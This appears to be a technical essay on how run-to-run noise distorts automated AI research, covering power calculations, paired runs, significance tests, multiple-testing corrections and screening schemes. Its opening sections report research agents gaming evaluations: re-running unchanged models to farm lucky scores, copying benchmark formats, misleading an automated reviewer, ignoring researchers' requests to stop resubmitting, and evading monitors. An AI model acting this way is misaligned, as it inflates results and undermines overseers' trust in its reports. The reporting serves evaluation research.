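After each session, a Claude Sonnet 5 judge read every agent's log, including its written reasoning, in pieces. It rated each piece from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat the agent carried out). The highest rating became the rating of the whole log, and 4 or more counted as an attempt to cheat, even if the attempt failed. Claude Opus 4.8 then reviewed each flagged log in full.

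This process confirmed cheating in 39 logs, or 2.4%, which the team excluded:

| Behaviour | Logs |
|---|---|
| Running an unchanged model again in the hope of a higher score | 26 |
| Building training data that copied a benchmark's format | 10 |
| Misleading the automated reviewer that approves proposals | 8 |

The counts add up to 44 because some agents did more than one of these things. One agent described its re-run as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked well, reached the top three on its leaderboard. None of the 39 became a reported result.

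The one success started from a strong method, which makes sense because re-running a mediocre method will rarely beat some 150 competitors, while running a leading method three times instead of once raises its expected best score by 0.85σ. Picking the best score across all methods probably inflated the results more than the 26 re-runs did. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best of roughly 150 noisy scores is biased upward, which would be true even if no agent had cheated.

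Most of the safeguards were designed for other problems, so an agent could run an unchanged method again and still pass them. Before training, one monitor checked the code for benchmark data and for help from larger models. Another compared the code with a written description, which the agent could not change after seeing its results. The agents never saw the test examples, and the operating system blocked their access to one further benchmark.

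The agents' briefing had rules about benchmark data, larger models, computing time and the number of models per round, but none about re-running a method. The judge that later read the logs treated reporting the best of many seeds as cheating, so some of the 26 agents may have broken a rule they were never given.

The final tests gave better protection against luck. Chen and colleagues chose among the leading methods by best score on the hidden benchmark, then tested the chosen methods with Petri, a tool in which a language model plays out difficult conversations with the trained model. They did not use the Petri scores to select methods. The chosen methods still beat the untrained model for almost every behaviour and conversation length, so their gains were not just luck on the original benchmarks.

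The 2.4% includes only detected cheating, and the true rate could well be higher. The second review covered only logs that the first judge had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but not find missed cases. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a test of whether language models can find reward hacks in full logs of automated research, and every monitor tested missed many of them. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. An agent that changed one setting each time and gave a scientific reason for each change would be harder to catch.

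### Near-duplicates and a noisy judge

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, calls it *lottery-farming* when an agent resubmits the same or nearly the same work until noise produces a high score. Its alignment team describes three experiments in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). In each session, four to six Claude agents typically worked for about 16 hours and made a couple of hundred submissions. An evaluator scored each submission on hidden data and posted the score on a shared leaderboard. Since the agents saw these scores, the hidden data served as a validation set.

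In the first experiment, the agents had to teach a model bundles of made-up concepts. The best score rose in steady steps, and the researcher in charge reported that the session had gone well. But one agent had decided the metric was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical settings. It explained that "the finalist takes my maximum", referring to the best-score rule in the table above.

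The team found this through check-ins, in which it copies an agent's conversation partway through a session and questions the copy. The questions include what the agent's goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. This agent said it would have stopped much earlier. A judge model then rates how well the agent's goal and behaviour match what the researcher wanted.

In another experiment, all the agents ended up lottery-farming by resubmitting identical text. Their task was to collect evidence and write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken hold among AI safety researchers, and language-model judges scored the text. One agent noted that the same text had scored 5.75 and then 3.0 in one part of the assessment, a drop equal to nearly two-thirds of the range across all drafts (3.0 to 7.33). After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed.

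The researchers tried to stop the resubmissions in three ways. First, they left comments asking the agents to try new things. The agents made slightly larger edits, then went back to resubmitting when the score didn't rise. Second, the researchers changed the scoring weights. The agents worked out that half of the score now came from a simulated debate, ran their own debates on local models, concluded that these were noisy too, and resumed resubmitting. Finally, the researchers supplied a version of the post that one of them had written. The agents submitted it, saw a low score and dropped it.

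The Arcadia team thinks the agents prioritised the original instruction to maximise the score over the later requests. The incentive explains the behaviour equally well, because none of the three measures removed the benefit of a new high score. The team could distinguish between the two explanations by keeping the instruction but counting each text's average score instead of its best.

A second session on the same task had no interventions, used Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Claude Fable 5, had a different number of agents and ran for 16 hours instead of six. The agents again resubmitted work to exploit noise in the judge's scores. One called an identical resubmission "a near-zero-downside probe". After a restart cleared its context, another stopped for a while and collected data from an online forum instead, but it went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place.

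The agents did much better in the remaining experiment, where they had to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. Their scores reached the maximum almost immediately. Once they could no longer raise their scores, they built harder tests for themselves and found a method that worked. A repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. This fits the idea that agents are more likely to farm a score they can still raise, although the tasks also differed in many other ways.

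The team chose these few cases as illustrations, so they show that lottery-farming happens but not how often. The check-ins are the agents' own accounts, and the team warns that an agent could lie in them. The question about competition may also be leading. The submissions are firmer evidence because a series of near-duplicates is visible whatever the agent says about it. The team suspects that telling the agents which conclusion to argue for in the blog-post task made bad behaviour more likely.

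### Does it help to forbid cheating?

Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, tested whether warning agents against invalid methods changes their behavior. They gave seven agents machine-learning tasks in which they could raise a public test score without making better predictions, and included the warning in the prompt for half of the runs. Judges found reward hacking in 60.2% of the runs without the warning and 54.0% of those with it. Most of the drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose by 8.3 points. Asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no clear difference either.

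Most of that cheating used shortcuts planted in the data, but one task had only random labels with two equally likely values, so no honest method could be right more than half the time on new data. The judges found reward hacking in only 16.3% of these runs, though they disagreed more here than elsewhere, with one flagging 11.7% and the other 21.0%.

Resubmitting guesses probably explains only some of these cases. In the flagged runs, the median accuracy gap between the public test and a hidden one was 25 percentage points. A gap that large could be luck in the smallest version of the task, which has 20 public test examples, because the best of ten random submissions would average about 67% on them. With 2,000 public examples, the best of ten would average less than 52%, so an agent would have to fit its predictions to the public labels to approach a 25-point gap.

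## How many repeated runs does a fair comparison need?

Warnings do little to stop agents from exploiting noise, so it makes sense to reduce the noise. The most direct way is to run each candidate several times and compare their average scores. The simplest case has one candidate and one baseline, both chosen before anyone has seen their results.

With k independent runs per side, each average has a standard error of σ/√k. The variances add, so the difference between the averages has a standard error of σ√(2/k). For a coding agent with σ = 1.5 percentage points, the standard error of the difference is 0.95 points with five runs per side and 0.47 with twenty.

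To plan a comparison, a team chooses the smallest true difference it wants to detect, δ, and two probabilities. The *false-positive rate* is the chance of declaring a worthless candidate better. *Power* is the chance of detecting a true difference of δ. Common choices are 5% and 80%, and each side then needs

k = 2(z_α + z_β)² σ²/δ²

runs. Here z_α is 1.645, because noise alone puts a worthless candidate more than 1.645 standard errors ahead only 5% of the time. That sets the bar. z_β is 0.84, because a candidate whose true gain lies 0.84 standard errors above the bar clears it 80% of the time. So δ must equal about 2.49 standard errors, and solving δ = 2.49σ√(2/k) for k gives the formula.

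Detecting a difference of one σ takes 13 runs per side. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, so 0.5σ takes 50 runs per side and 0.1σ takes about 1,240. For the coding agent, confirming a 2-point gain takes 7 runs per side, and a 1-point gain takes 28. On a benchmark of 500 problems, confirming the 1-point gain requires 28,000 attempts across both sides. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend calculating the required number of runs before claiming a small improvement.

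These figures are for a one-sided test, which checks only whether the candidate is better. A two-sided test, which can detect a difference in either direction, needs 16 runs instead of 13 at δ = σ. The formula also assumes σ is known. Estimating it from the same runs adds about one run to each side of the comparison.

### What three or five runs can show

Reinforcement learning papers have often reported five runs or fewer. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated how often such comparisons detect a real difference. The table gives their results for Welch's t-test, two-sided at the 5% level, with normal noise.

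| Runs per side | True difference 0.5σ | True difference σ | True difference 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 12% | 37% |
| 5 | 9% | 27% | 77% |
| 10 | 19% | 55% | 99% |
| 20 | 34% | 86% | almost 100% |

Five runs are enough to detect a large effect but will usually miss a difference of one σ. A non-significant result from five runs is therefore very weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

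Low power also inflates the measured gains that pass the test. Suppose the true gain is 0.5σ, each side gets five runs, and σ is known. The one-sided test detects the gain about 20% of the time. When it does, the measured gain averages 1.39σ, nearly three times the true gain, because only samples that overestimate the gain pass.

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* how misleading five runs can be. They trained a simulated running robot ten times with identical settings and different seeds, then split the runs into two sets of five. The average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. However, there are 126 ways to split ten runs into two sets of five, and some are bound to look extreme.

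In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran the same program under two names, "Algo1" and "Algo2", with five seeds each, and found a significant difference (p = 0.031). They told readers that the programs were identical only after presenting this result.

More test questions cannot replace more runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison in which one task seemed to improve by 0.300. In repeated runs, both configurations scored 0.800 every time. A significance test on the original scores was correct about those two runs, but two runs were not enough to show that the methods differed.

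### How well do a few runs measure σ?

A team can measure σ by rerunning the baseline with only the seed changed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) did this for a fine-tuned language model and used the spread to show how much scores vary from "doing nothing at all". The variation from training was roughly twice the sampling error of its 1,000-question benchmark. On smaller tasks, however, Bouthillier and colleagues had found that the choice of data mattered more than the training seed, so measuring the noise is safer than assuming its size.

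A few runs give only a rough estimate of σ, though. If the noise is normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for σ from five runs extends from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With three runs the range is 0.5 to 6.3 times, and with twenty it is 0.8 to 1.5 times. Because the required number of runs, k, depends on σ², a five-run pilot leaves k uncertain by a factor of more than 20.

Colas and colleagues give an example in which a five-run pilot underestimates σ by 40%, leading a team to plan 7 runs per side when it needs 17. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the final comparison than the formula gives.

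An experiment loop can often estimate σ with less extra compute. If noise is similar across candidates, half the squared difference between a candidate's two scores is an unbiased estimate of σ². Averaging these estimates over 20 candidates, each run twice, and taking the square root gives an estimate of σ about as precise as one from 21 runs of a single candidate.

It is better to set δ to the smallest gain worth having than to the gain measured in the pilot. Colas and colleagues used the pilot gain when they compared two versions of a learning algorithm whose pilot averages differed by 1,382 points. They calculated that ten runs per side would be enough, and they did find a significant difference with ten. But teams tend to follow up pilots that look promising, so selection bias inflates the measured gain, and a second study planned around it will be too small.

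### Pairing runs

Some noise can be cancelled instead of averaged away. In a paired comparison, the baseline and the candidate share a seed and a data split in the first pair, share a new seed and split in the second, and so on. The team then analyses the differences within pairs. If ρ is the correlation between paired scores, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/k

Pairing multiplies the required number of runs by the same factor, 1 − ρ. Detecting a difference of 0.5σ takes 50 runs per side without pairing, 25 with pairing at ρ = 0.5, and about 5 at ρ = 0.9.

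Results from runs that share a seed can be highly correlated. In *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, Sharma (2025) trained a simulated government to set taxes for 100 households, with and without a universal basic income. Both conditions used the same 22 seeds. The correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99, depending on the government's goal and the outcome measured. In one setting, the basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039. The 95% interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing, but −0.097 to 0.018 when the analysis ignored the pairs.

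Sharma's explanation is that training settled into one of a few tax regimes, depending largely on the seed. Adding a basic income made only small adjustments within that regime. This evidence comes from one simulator and one kind of change, and there are good reasons to expect shared seeds to help less when training neural networks.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) trained small image classifiers with separate seeds for the initial weights, the data order and the random alterations of the training images. After 64 passes through the data, varying any one of the three seeds produced about as much spread in accuracy as varying all of them. This implies that runs sharing two of the seeds have nearly uncorrelated scores. Even a slight change to one initial weight made runs diverge.

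A candidate's code change usually disturbs training much more than that, so ρ may be close to zero when the two sides share only a training seed. The change can also alter the order in which the program draws random numbers, and then the same seed no longer gives the same initial weights. After one pass through the data, varying one source produced 25–40% less variance than varying all three, so shared seeds may help more in very short runs.

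Sharing data is more dependable, because an unusually hard set of test questions lowers both scores. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever in doubt because it might help and would not hurt, which is nearly right. However, pairing makes the comparison noisier if ρ is negative. If ρ is zero and there are few runs, pairing slightly weakens the test, which must estimate the noise from k differences instead of 2k scores. With five pairs, the measured gain must exceed 2.13 standard errors to be significant at the one-sided 5% level, compared with 1.86 for an unpaired test.

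### Testing ten scores

Suppose a baseline and a candidate each get five runs, with these made-up scores:

| Pair | Baseline | Candidate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.2 | 72.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 73.0 | 74.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 70.1 | 71.6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 72.4 | 72.8 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 1.6 |
| Average | 71.7 | 72.9 | 1.2 |

Suppose first that the runs share nothing, so it doesn't matter which ones are in the same row. *Welch's t-test* divides the gain by its estimated standard error and allows the two sides to have different amounts of noise. The standard deviations are 1.12 and 1.17, so the standard error is √(1.12²/5 + 1.17²/5), or 0.72, and t = 1.2/0.72 = 1.66. The one-sided p-value, the chance of a t at least this large if the candidate is no better, is 6.8%, so the gain narrowly misses significance at the 5% level.

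Welch's test assumes independent runs and roughly normal scores. Colas and colleagues found in simulations that it was the most reliable of the tests they compared when the scores broke these assumptions. Its false-positive rate still reached about 10% when one of the two sets of scores was skewed, and they suggest using a stricter significance level, such as 1%, when in doubt.

A *permutation test* does not assume that scores are normally distributed. If the candidate makes no difference, the labels "baseline" and "candidate" are interchangeable, so the test calculates the gain for every way of assigning them. There are 252 ways to divide ten scores into two sets of five, and 18 of them give a gain of 1.2 or more, so p is 18/252, or 7.1%. With three runs per side there are only 20 divisions, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 5%.

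Colas and colleagues' warning against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs applies to the approximate version they used, not to an exact test, which counts every possible relabelling of the runs. Their version declared a difference in about 30% of simulated comparisons with two runs per side. An exact test cannot declare a difference at the 5% level with so few runs, because its p-value is never below 1/6. It keeps to its stated false-positive rate as long as the labels are interchangeable, which they are not if one side is noisier.

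The *bootstrap* treats the five scores on each side as the whole population. It draws five from each side with replacement, records the difference between the averages, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 90% of the differences runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.3. This range excludes zero, so the difference counts as an improvement under the bootstrap but not under the other two tests. The bootstrap is overconfident because five scores tend to understate the spread of the population, and it does not correct for this. Colas and colleagues advise against using it with fewer than 50 runs.

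Now suppose that each row shared a seed and a data split. The paired scores have a correlation of 0.89, so their differences have a standard deviation of only 0.53. The standard error falls to 0.24, t rises to 5.0, and the one-sided p-value is 0.4%. The paired permutation test swaps the labels within each row. Only one of the 32 arrangements gives a gain of 1.2 or more, so p is 3.1%, the lowest possible value with five pairs. With four pairs, the lowest would be 6.25%. The team has to decide on pairing when it designs the runs, because matching up unrelated runs afterwards to get a lower p-value would be another way of exploiting noise.

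### When is a real gain large enough to matter?

A significant difference is one that noise alone would rarely produce. It can still be tiny, since enough runs will make any real difference significant. With 1,240 runs per side, a team can detect a gain of 0.1σ, even though a single run of the better method would beat a single run of the other only 53% of the time.

Bouthillier and colleagues propose judging methods by the *probability of outperforming*, the chance that method A scores higher than method B when both are run once. They count an improvement as significant if the confidence interval for this probability lies entirely above 50%, and as meaningful if the interval also extends above 75%. They chose 75% because it separated noise well from published improvements on their five tasks. For unpaired scores with normal noise, a 75% probability corresponds to a gain of about 0.95σ. Distinguishing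 75% from 50% with 95% power takes 29 runs per method.

In simulations with 50 runs per method, this rule had a false-positive rate of about 5% and missed about 30% of meaningful improvements. Comparing single runs missed about 75%. Comparing averages missed about 90%, mainly because it required a gain of 2σ, a threshold chosen to match typical published improvements.

The criterion requires only the top of the interval to exceed 75%, so a result can count as meaningful when the true probability may be 55%. The recommended bootstrap method for calculating the interval also fails with few runs. In the example above, the candidate won all five pairs, so every resample also contains five wins and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. An exact calculation shows that five wins out of five are compatible with a true probability as low as 55%.

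Pairing also changes the probability that the candidate beats the baseline. With a gain of 0.5σ, that probability is 64% for unrelated runs but 87% for pairs with ρ = 0.9. In the example above, the candidate wins every paired comparison, but it wins only 19 of 25 (76%) when every candidate score is compared with every baseline score. A 75% threshold therefore means little unless the team says how it formed the pairs.

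It is often simpler to state the smallest useful gain in points and compare it with a confidence interval. The 90% interval for the paired example runs from 0.7 to 1.7 points. If the team needs a gain of 0.5 points to justify a slower program, the candidate is good enough. If it needs one point, five pairs are too few to show whether the gain is that large, even though the result is statistically significant.

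### What happened when researchers reran published gains

In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, Yuan and Zobel (2025) trained several common language models 100 times each on up to three classification tasks. Papers had claimed that one of these models beat another by 0.008 to 0.017 on scales from 0 to 1. When Yuan and Zobel varied only the random seed, scores on the task of judging the sentiment of financial news had standard deviations of 0.11 for BERT, 0.18 for RoBERTa and 0.21 for XLNet. With standard deviations this large, confirming a gap of 0.017 between BERT and RoBERTa would take more than 900 training runs of each.

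Those spreads may be larger than a careful team would see. Yuan and Zobel used standard settings without tuning them for each model, and some of their results look as if the model gave every example the same answer. Tuning might prevent such failures and reduce the noise considerably. Even so, a gap of 0.017 between models trained only once each would be weak evidence.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested released models that other teams had trained to solve mathematics problems. They used the same software and type of hardware throughout and tuned the sampling settings for each model. They ran each model ten times on the three smallest tests and three times on three larger ones, with a different seed for each run. The smallest tests included the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a competition with 30 problems a year.

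Several of the models were trained by reinforcement learning from the same small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B. The table shows the average percentage of problems each model solved and the standard deviation between runs. It also shows the gain over the starting model and the standard error of that gain, both calculated from these figures.

| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain (standard error) | AIME 2025 | Gain (standard error) |
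|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | | 22.3 ± 5.2 | |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 2.6 (2.9) | 22.7 ± 5.6 | 0.4 (2.4) |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 6.0 (2.3) | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 1.7 (2.6) |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 7.6 (2.0) | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 4.7 (2.0) |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 8.3 (2.6) | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 8.0 (2.1) |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10–15% on AIME and two other tests, but in the retest none of its three models was significantly better than the starting model. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly.

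Their case against the others is partly too strict. One of their charts compares the models' average scores with the spread of the starting model's single runs, but the standard error of a ten-run average is only about a third as large as that spread. Judging by the standard errors in the table, noise between runs is unlikely to explain the gains STILL-3 and FastCuRL made on AIME 2024. STILL-3's gain mostly disappeared on the 2025 problems, and FastCuRL's shrank. This fits another of the paper's conclusions, that some of these models had overfitted to the older test, which more runs on the 2024 problems would not have revealed.

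Large gains were easy to confirm. For example, reinforcement learning with a method called Oat-Zero raised the score of a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from 64.3% to 79.4% on a 500-problem test. The standard deviations were 0.5 points or less, so three runs were more than enough to confirm the gain.

The retest also shows why a fair comparison needs its own baseline runs instead of a published score. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points, even after averaging over seeds. They did not retrain the models, so the seeds changed only how the finished models sampled answers. The results therefore show whether a particular released model is better than its starting point. Testing whether the training method reliably produces better models would require repeating the training too.

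## How should a limited budget be divided between new ideas and repeat runs?

A fair test of one small change can take dozens of runs, and each repeat uses computing that could have been used to test another idea. A budget of 100 runs could cover 100 candidates once each, four candidates 25 times each, or something in between.

We can find the best split with the earlier formula for a winner's true gain. The table gives that gain in units of σ, the run-to-run noise, when every candidate gets the same number of runs and the loop picks the one with the highest average. τ is again the spread of the candidates' true effects.

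| Candidates × runs each | τ = 0.2σ | τ = 0.5σ | τ = σ | τ = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 1.77 | 4.49 |
| 50 × 2 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 1.84 | 4.24 |
| 20 × 5 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 1.70 | 3.64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 1.47 | 3.04 |
| 4 × 25 | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1.01 | 2.05 |

At τ = 0.2σ, the best split is about 10 candidates with ten runs each. Going from 100 candidates to 10 lowers the expected maximum c(n) from 2.51 to 1.54, but the extra runs per candidate make the choice 2.7 times as effective. Going from 10 to 4 lowers c(n) by another third and makes the choice only about a third more effective, which is not enough to compensate. Any number of candidates from 4 to 25 gives an expected gain of about 0.15σ or more, so a rough estimate of τ is enough.

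As τ/σ grows, the best split moves towards more candidates and fewer repeats. At τ = 2σ, it is best to run each candidate once. With a larger budget, both the number of candidates and the number of repeats should increase. With 1,000 runs at τ = 0.2σ, about 25 candidates with 40 runs each is close to optimal, though the gain only doubles, to 0.31σ.

Gains can be large relative to run-to-run noise at the start of a search. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026) tested three changes to a version of autoresearch on a small Apple computer. The noise was large, at 0.038 bits per byte, but halving the model's depth setting improved the score by about nine times that amount, and halving the batch improved it by about three times that amount. One run of each would usually have been enough to show the gain.

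Gains tend to shrink as a search goes on. In one 75-experiment session of *AutoScientists* on the same kind of task, the first two accepted changes gained 9.0σ and 3.6σ, and the next five gained between 0.4σ and 1.9σ. Accepted gains do not directly measure τ, but the decline suggests that a loop should begin with single runs and add repeats later.

### Screening first, then confirming

Equal allocation spends as many runs on weak candidates as on strong ones. A loop can do better in two stages:

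1. Run every candidate once.
2. Keep the few with the highest scores as finalists.
3. Run the finalists and the incumbent several times each on fresh seeds.
4. Compare them on the fresh scores only.
5. Replace the incumbent if the best finalist wins by a margin chosen in advance.

With 100 runs, a loop could screen 40 candidates once each and then give ten fresh runs each to five finalists and the incumbent. At τ = 0.2σ, the finalist with the highest fresh average has an expected true gain of about 0.18σ. The best equal split gives 0.16σ and leaves no runs for the incumbent. The advantage is small because a single run is too noisy to rank such similar candidates reliably, so the five finalists are on average only 0.06σ better than a typical candidate.

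The finalists' screening scores are 1.62σ above average, but about 1.56σ of that is luck. If the loop averages a finalist's screening score with its ten fresh scores, 0.14σ of that luck remains, nearly as much as the winner's true gain. With only one fresh score, 0.78σ remains. The incumbent's fresh average isn't inflated in this way, so the comparison favours the finalists. Including the screening scores helps a little in identifying the best finalist, but it biases the comparison with the incumbent.

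The fresh runs are also used to pick the winner, so the winner's average is still about 0.31σ too high. A published figure therefore requires one more set of runs for the winner alone.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues used different data, rather than different seeds, for the two stages. They used one hidden tenth of the labelled examples to guide their agent's search and a different hidden tenth, which neither the agent nor the search used, to choose which solution to submit.

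The margin in step 5 depends on what the loop is for. The difference between two ten-run averages has a standard error of 0.45σ, so a finalist that is truly 0.2σ better would pass a one-sided 5% test only about 12% of the time. Detecting it with 80% power would take about 310 runs per side. A loop that requires significance will therefore discard most small improvements. If keeping a useless change does no harm, it may be better to accept the leader and test the accumulated changes together at the end. A stricter margin makes more sense when each change slows the program or makes it harder to maintain.

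### Testing many candidates

A test at the 5% level gives each useless candidate a 5% chance of passing. If a loop tests 100 useless candidates, five pass on average, and the chance that at least one passes is over 99% if the tests are independent. Even if 10 of the 100 are real improvements and the test has 80% power, the loop accepts on average 8 real improvements and 4.5 useless changes, so more than a third of what it accepts is useless.

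*Holm's correction* keeps the chance of even one false acceptance at 5%. It sorts the m p-values from lowest to highest, compares the lowest with a limit of 5%/m, the next with 5%/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit. Suppose five finalists have p-values of 0.4%, 1.1%, 2.0%, 3.8% and 30%. The first two pass because they are below their limits of 1% and 1.25%. The third exceeds its limit of 1.67%, so the loop accepts only the first two finalists.

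*False-discovery control* limits the average share of accepted changes that are useless. The most common version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, compares the i-th lowest p-value with a limit of i × 5%/m and accepts every change up to the last one within its limit. In the example, the limits are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, so it accepts four finalists. This procedure often suits a loop better, because a loop can tolerate a few useless changes. Holm's guarantee is more appropriate for a published claim about one particular change.

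Stricter significance levels require more runs. Detecting a true gain of σ with 80% power takes 13 runs per side at the 5% level, but 35 at the 0.05% level that Holm's correction sets for the lowest of 100 p-values. Screening reduces this to 21 runs per side, because the fresh scores are independent of the screening scores and the loop has to correct only for the five finalists.

These corrections cover one batch of tests, but a loop may keep running batches with no fixed end. One solution is to give round j a false-positive rate of 5%/(j(j + 1)). The rates start at 2.5%, 0.83% and 0.42%, and they never total more than 5% however long the loop runs. By round 20 the rate is 0.012%, so hardly any changes pass. Online versions of false-discovery control are less strict because each accepted change raises the false-positive rate allowed in later tests.

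### Stopping when a result looks good

An agent that checks its scores as they arrive may stop as soon as the difference becomes significant. An ordinary significance test assumes that the number of runs was fixed beforehand, and each extra check adds another chance of a false positive. With unlimited runs, the test will eventually find a significant difference even if the candidate is no better. Applying a two-sided 5% test after each of five equal batches of runs raises the false-positive rate to 14%. The rate is 19% with ten checks and 25% with 20.

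*Always-valid tests* keep their false-positive rate no matter when the agent looks or stops. A simple version starts with the number M = 1 and chooses a gain δ worth detecting. After each new pair of runs, one of the candidate and one of the incumbent, it multiplies M by how much more likely the observed difference is under a true gain of δ than under no gain. If S is the sum of the differences after t pairs of independent runs with normal noise, then

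log M = δS/(2σ²) − tδ²/(4σ²)

The loop accepts the candidate when M reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, M behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays a fair or losing game. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1/20, whatever their stopping rule.

The loop can also drop a candidate when M falls to 0.1. This does not raise the false-positive rate, and it drops a candidate with a true gain of δ at most 10% of the time. With this rule and δ = σ, a useless candidate takes about 10 pairs on average, and a candidate with a true gain of σ takes about 12. A fixed test with 90% power always takes 18 runs per side.

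In exchange, the measured gain has to be larger at any given point. After 13 pairs it must reach 0.96σ, compared with 0.65σ in a fixed test planned for 13 pairs. The calculation also assumes that σ is known, and underestimating it makes false acceptances more common. For five finalists, the loop can raise the acceptance threshold from 20 to 100 to correct for the number of tests.

### Racing and successive halving

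Screening makes one cut. Two older families of search methods make several, so that the strongest candidates collect the most runs.

*Successive halving* drops candidates on a fixed schedule. It might give 16 candidates one run each, then give the best eight two more runs each, the best four another four each, and the best two another eight each. That takes 64 runs, and the last two candidates end up with 15 each. If the final choice uses all 15 scores, it includes the early ones that were high partly by luck, so the winner still needs fresh runs.

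The total compute is known in advance, but noise makes the first cut unreliable. If τ = 0.2σ, the best of 100 candidates would be about 0.5σ better than average. After a single run, a candidate that good lands in the lower half 31% of the time. With four runs per candidate before the first cut, this falls to 16%. A candidate that is 2σ better than average lands in the lower half after one run only about 2% of the time, so aggressive early cuts suit searches where candidates differ widely.

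In *racing*, the loop instead gives all candidates runs in turn and drops one only when a test shows that it is worse than the leader. This protects good candidates from an unlucky start, but when the differences are small, few are eliminated early and racing uses almost as many runs as equal allocation. Two equally good candidates could race forever, so a race also needs a limit on runs. Because racing tests the candidates repeatedly, it needs always-valid tests or a similar correction.

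In machine learning, successive halving often reduces training time rather than the number of repeats. Every candidate trains briefly, and only the better half continues. This adds an error that more seeds don't fix, because some good candidates start slowly. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that searched for better ways to train a small language model. One of them, Codex, sometimes stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying. Loss can fall considerably in that last phase, so an earlier comparison can rank two candidates in the wrong order.

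### A 2σ gate for spacecraft controllers

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to tune neural networks that learned to steer a simulated spacecraft by imitating an optimal-control solver. In the first task the spacecraft had to reach a target, and in the second it had to dock without entering a forbidden zone.

Their procedure is a form of screen-then-confirm. During the search, the agent runs each configuration once, and the loop rejects any configuration it has already tried. Afterwards, the system reruns the top few on fresh seeds. It accepts a configuration only if that configuration's average on the fresh seeds beats a fixed baseline's average by at least 2σ. In the docking task, the network must also meet the safety requirements on every seed.

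Ten seeds of the baseline missed the target by an average of 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26 metres. Ten fresh seeds of the chosen configuration missed by an average of 0.101 metres, an improvement of about 15σ. The docking score improved by 5.2σ.

Rerunning the configurations with fresh seeds also changed which one won. In the docking task, a network with 128 units per layer had the best single run, at 0.33 (lower is better), but averaged 0.61 over ten fresh seeds. A network with 256 units averaged 0.38 and varied much less.

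The gate lets through very few useless configurations. It requires a gap of 2σ, where σ is the standard deviation of single runs, and with ten seeds per side that gap equals about 4.5 standard errors. If the noise is normal and similar on both sides, a configuration no better than the baseline passes less than one time in a thousand, even allowing for error in the estimate of σ. But a real gain has to be larger than 2σ to pass reliably, because a true gain of 2σ passes only about half the time.

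However, the gate compares results with the original baseline, not the incumbent. Once a search has found one big improvement, later changes can be useless or somewhat harmful and the combined changes will still pass. In the first task, the best of 60 random configurations missed by 0.635 metres in its single run. If that result held up on fresh seeds, it would pass the gate by beating the baseline by 13σ, so passing is weak evidence that the agent's later choices were good.

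Jain and Linares partly address this by undoing the agent's edits one at a time. In the docking task, only the edits to the number of demonstrations and the length of training had a clear effect on their own. A version with just those two edits still passed the gate, beating the baseline by about 5σ.

The baseline's σ is also too large for comparing good configurations. The winning configuration in the first task varied by only 0.007 metres between seeds, 37 times less than the baseline. During the search, the loop labels a run "confirmed" if it beats the best so far by at least σ. With σ at 0.26 metres, no run can get that label once the best distance is below 0.26 metres, because a distance cannot be negative.

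### The NanoGPT speedrun's rule for records

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest, started by Keller Jordan, to train a small language model to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the early records, which fell from 45 minutes to 31.4 and then 24.9. Recent gains are much smaller. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) reported 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds.

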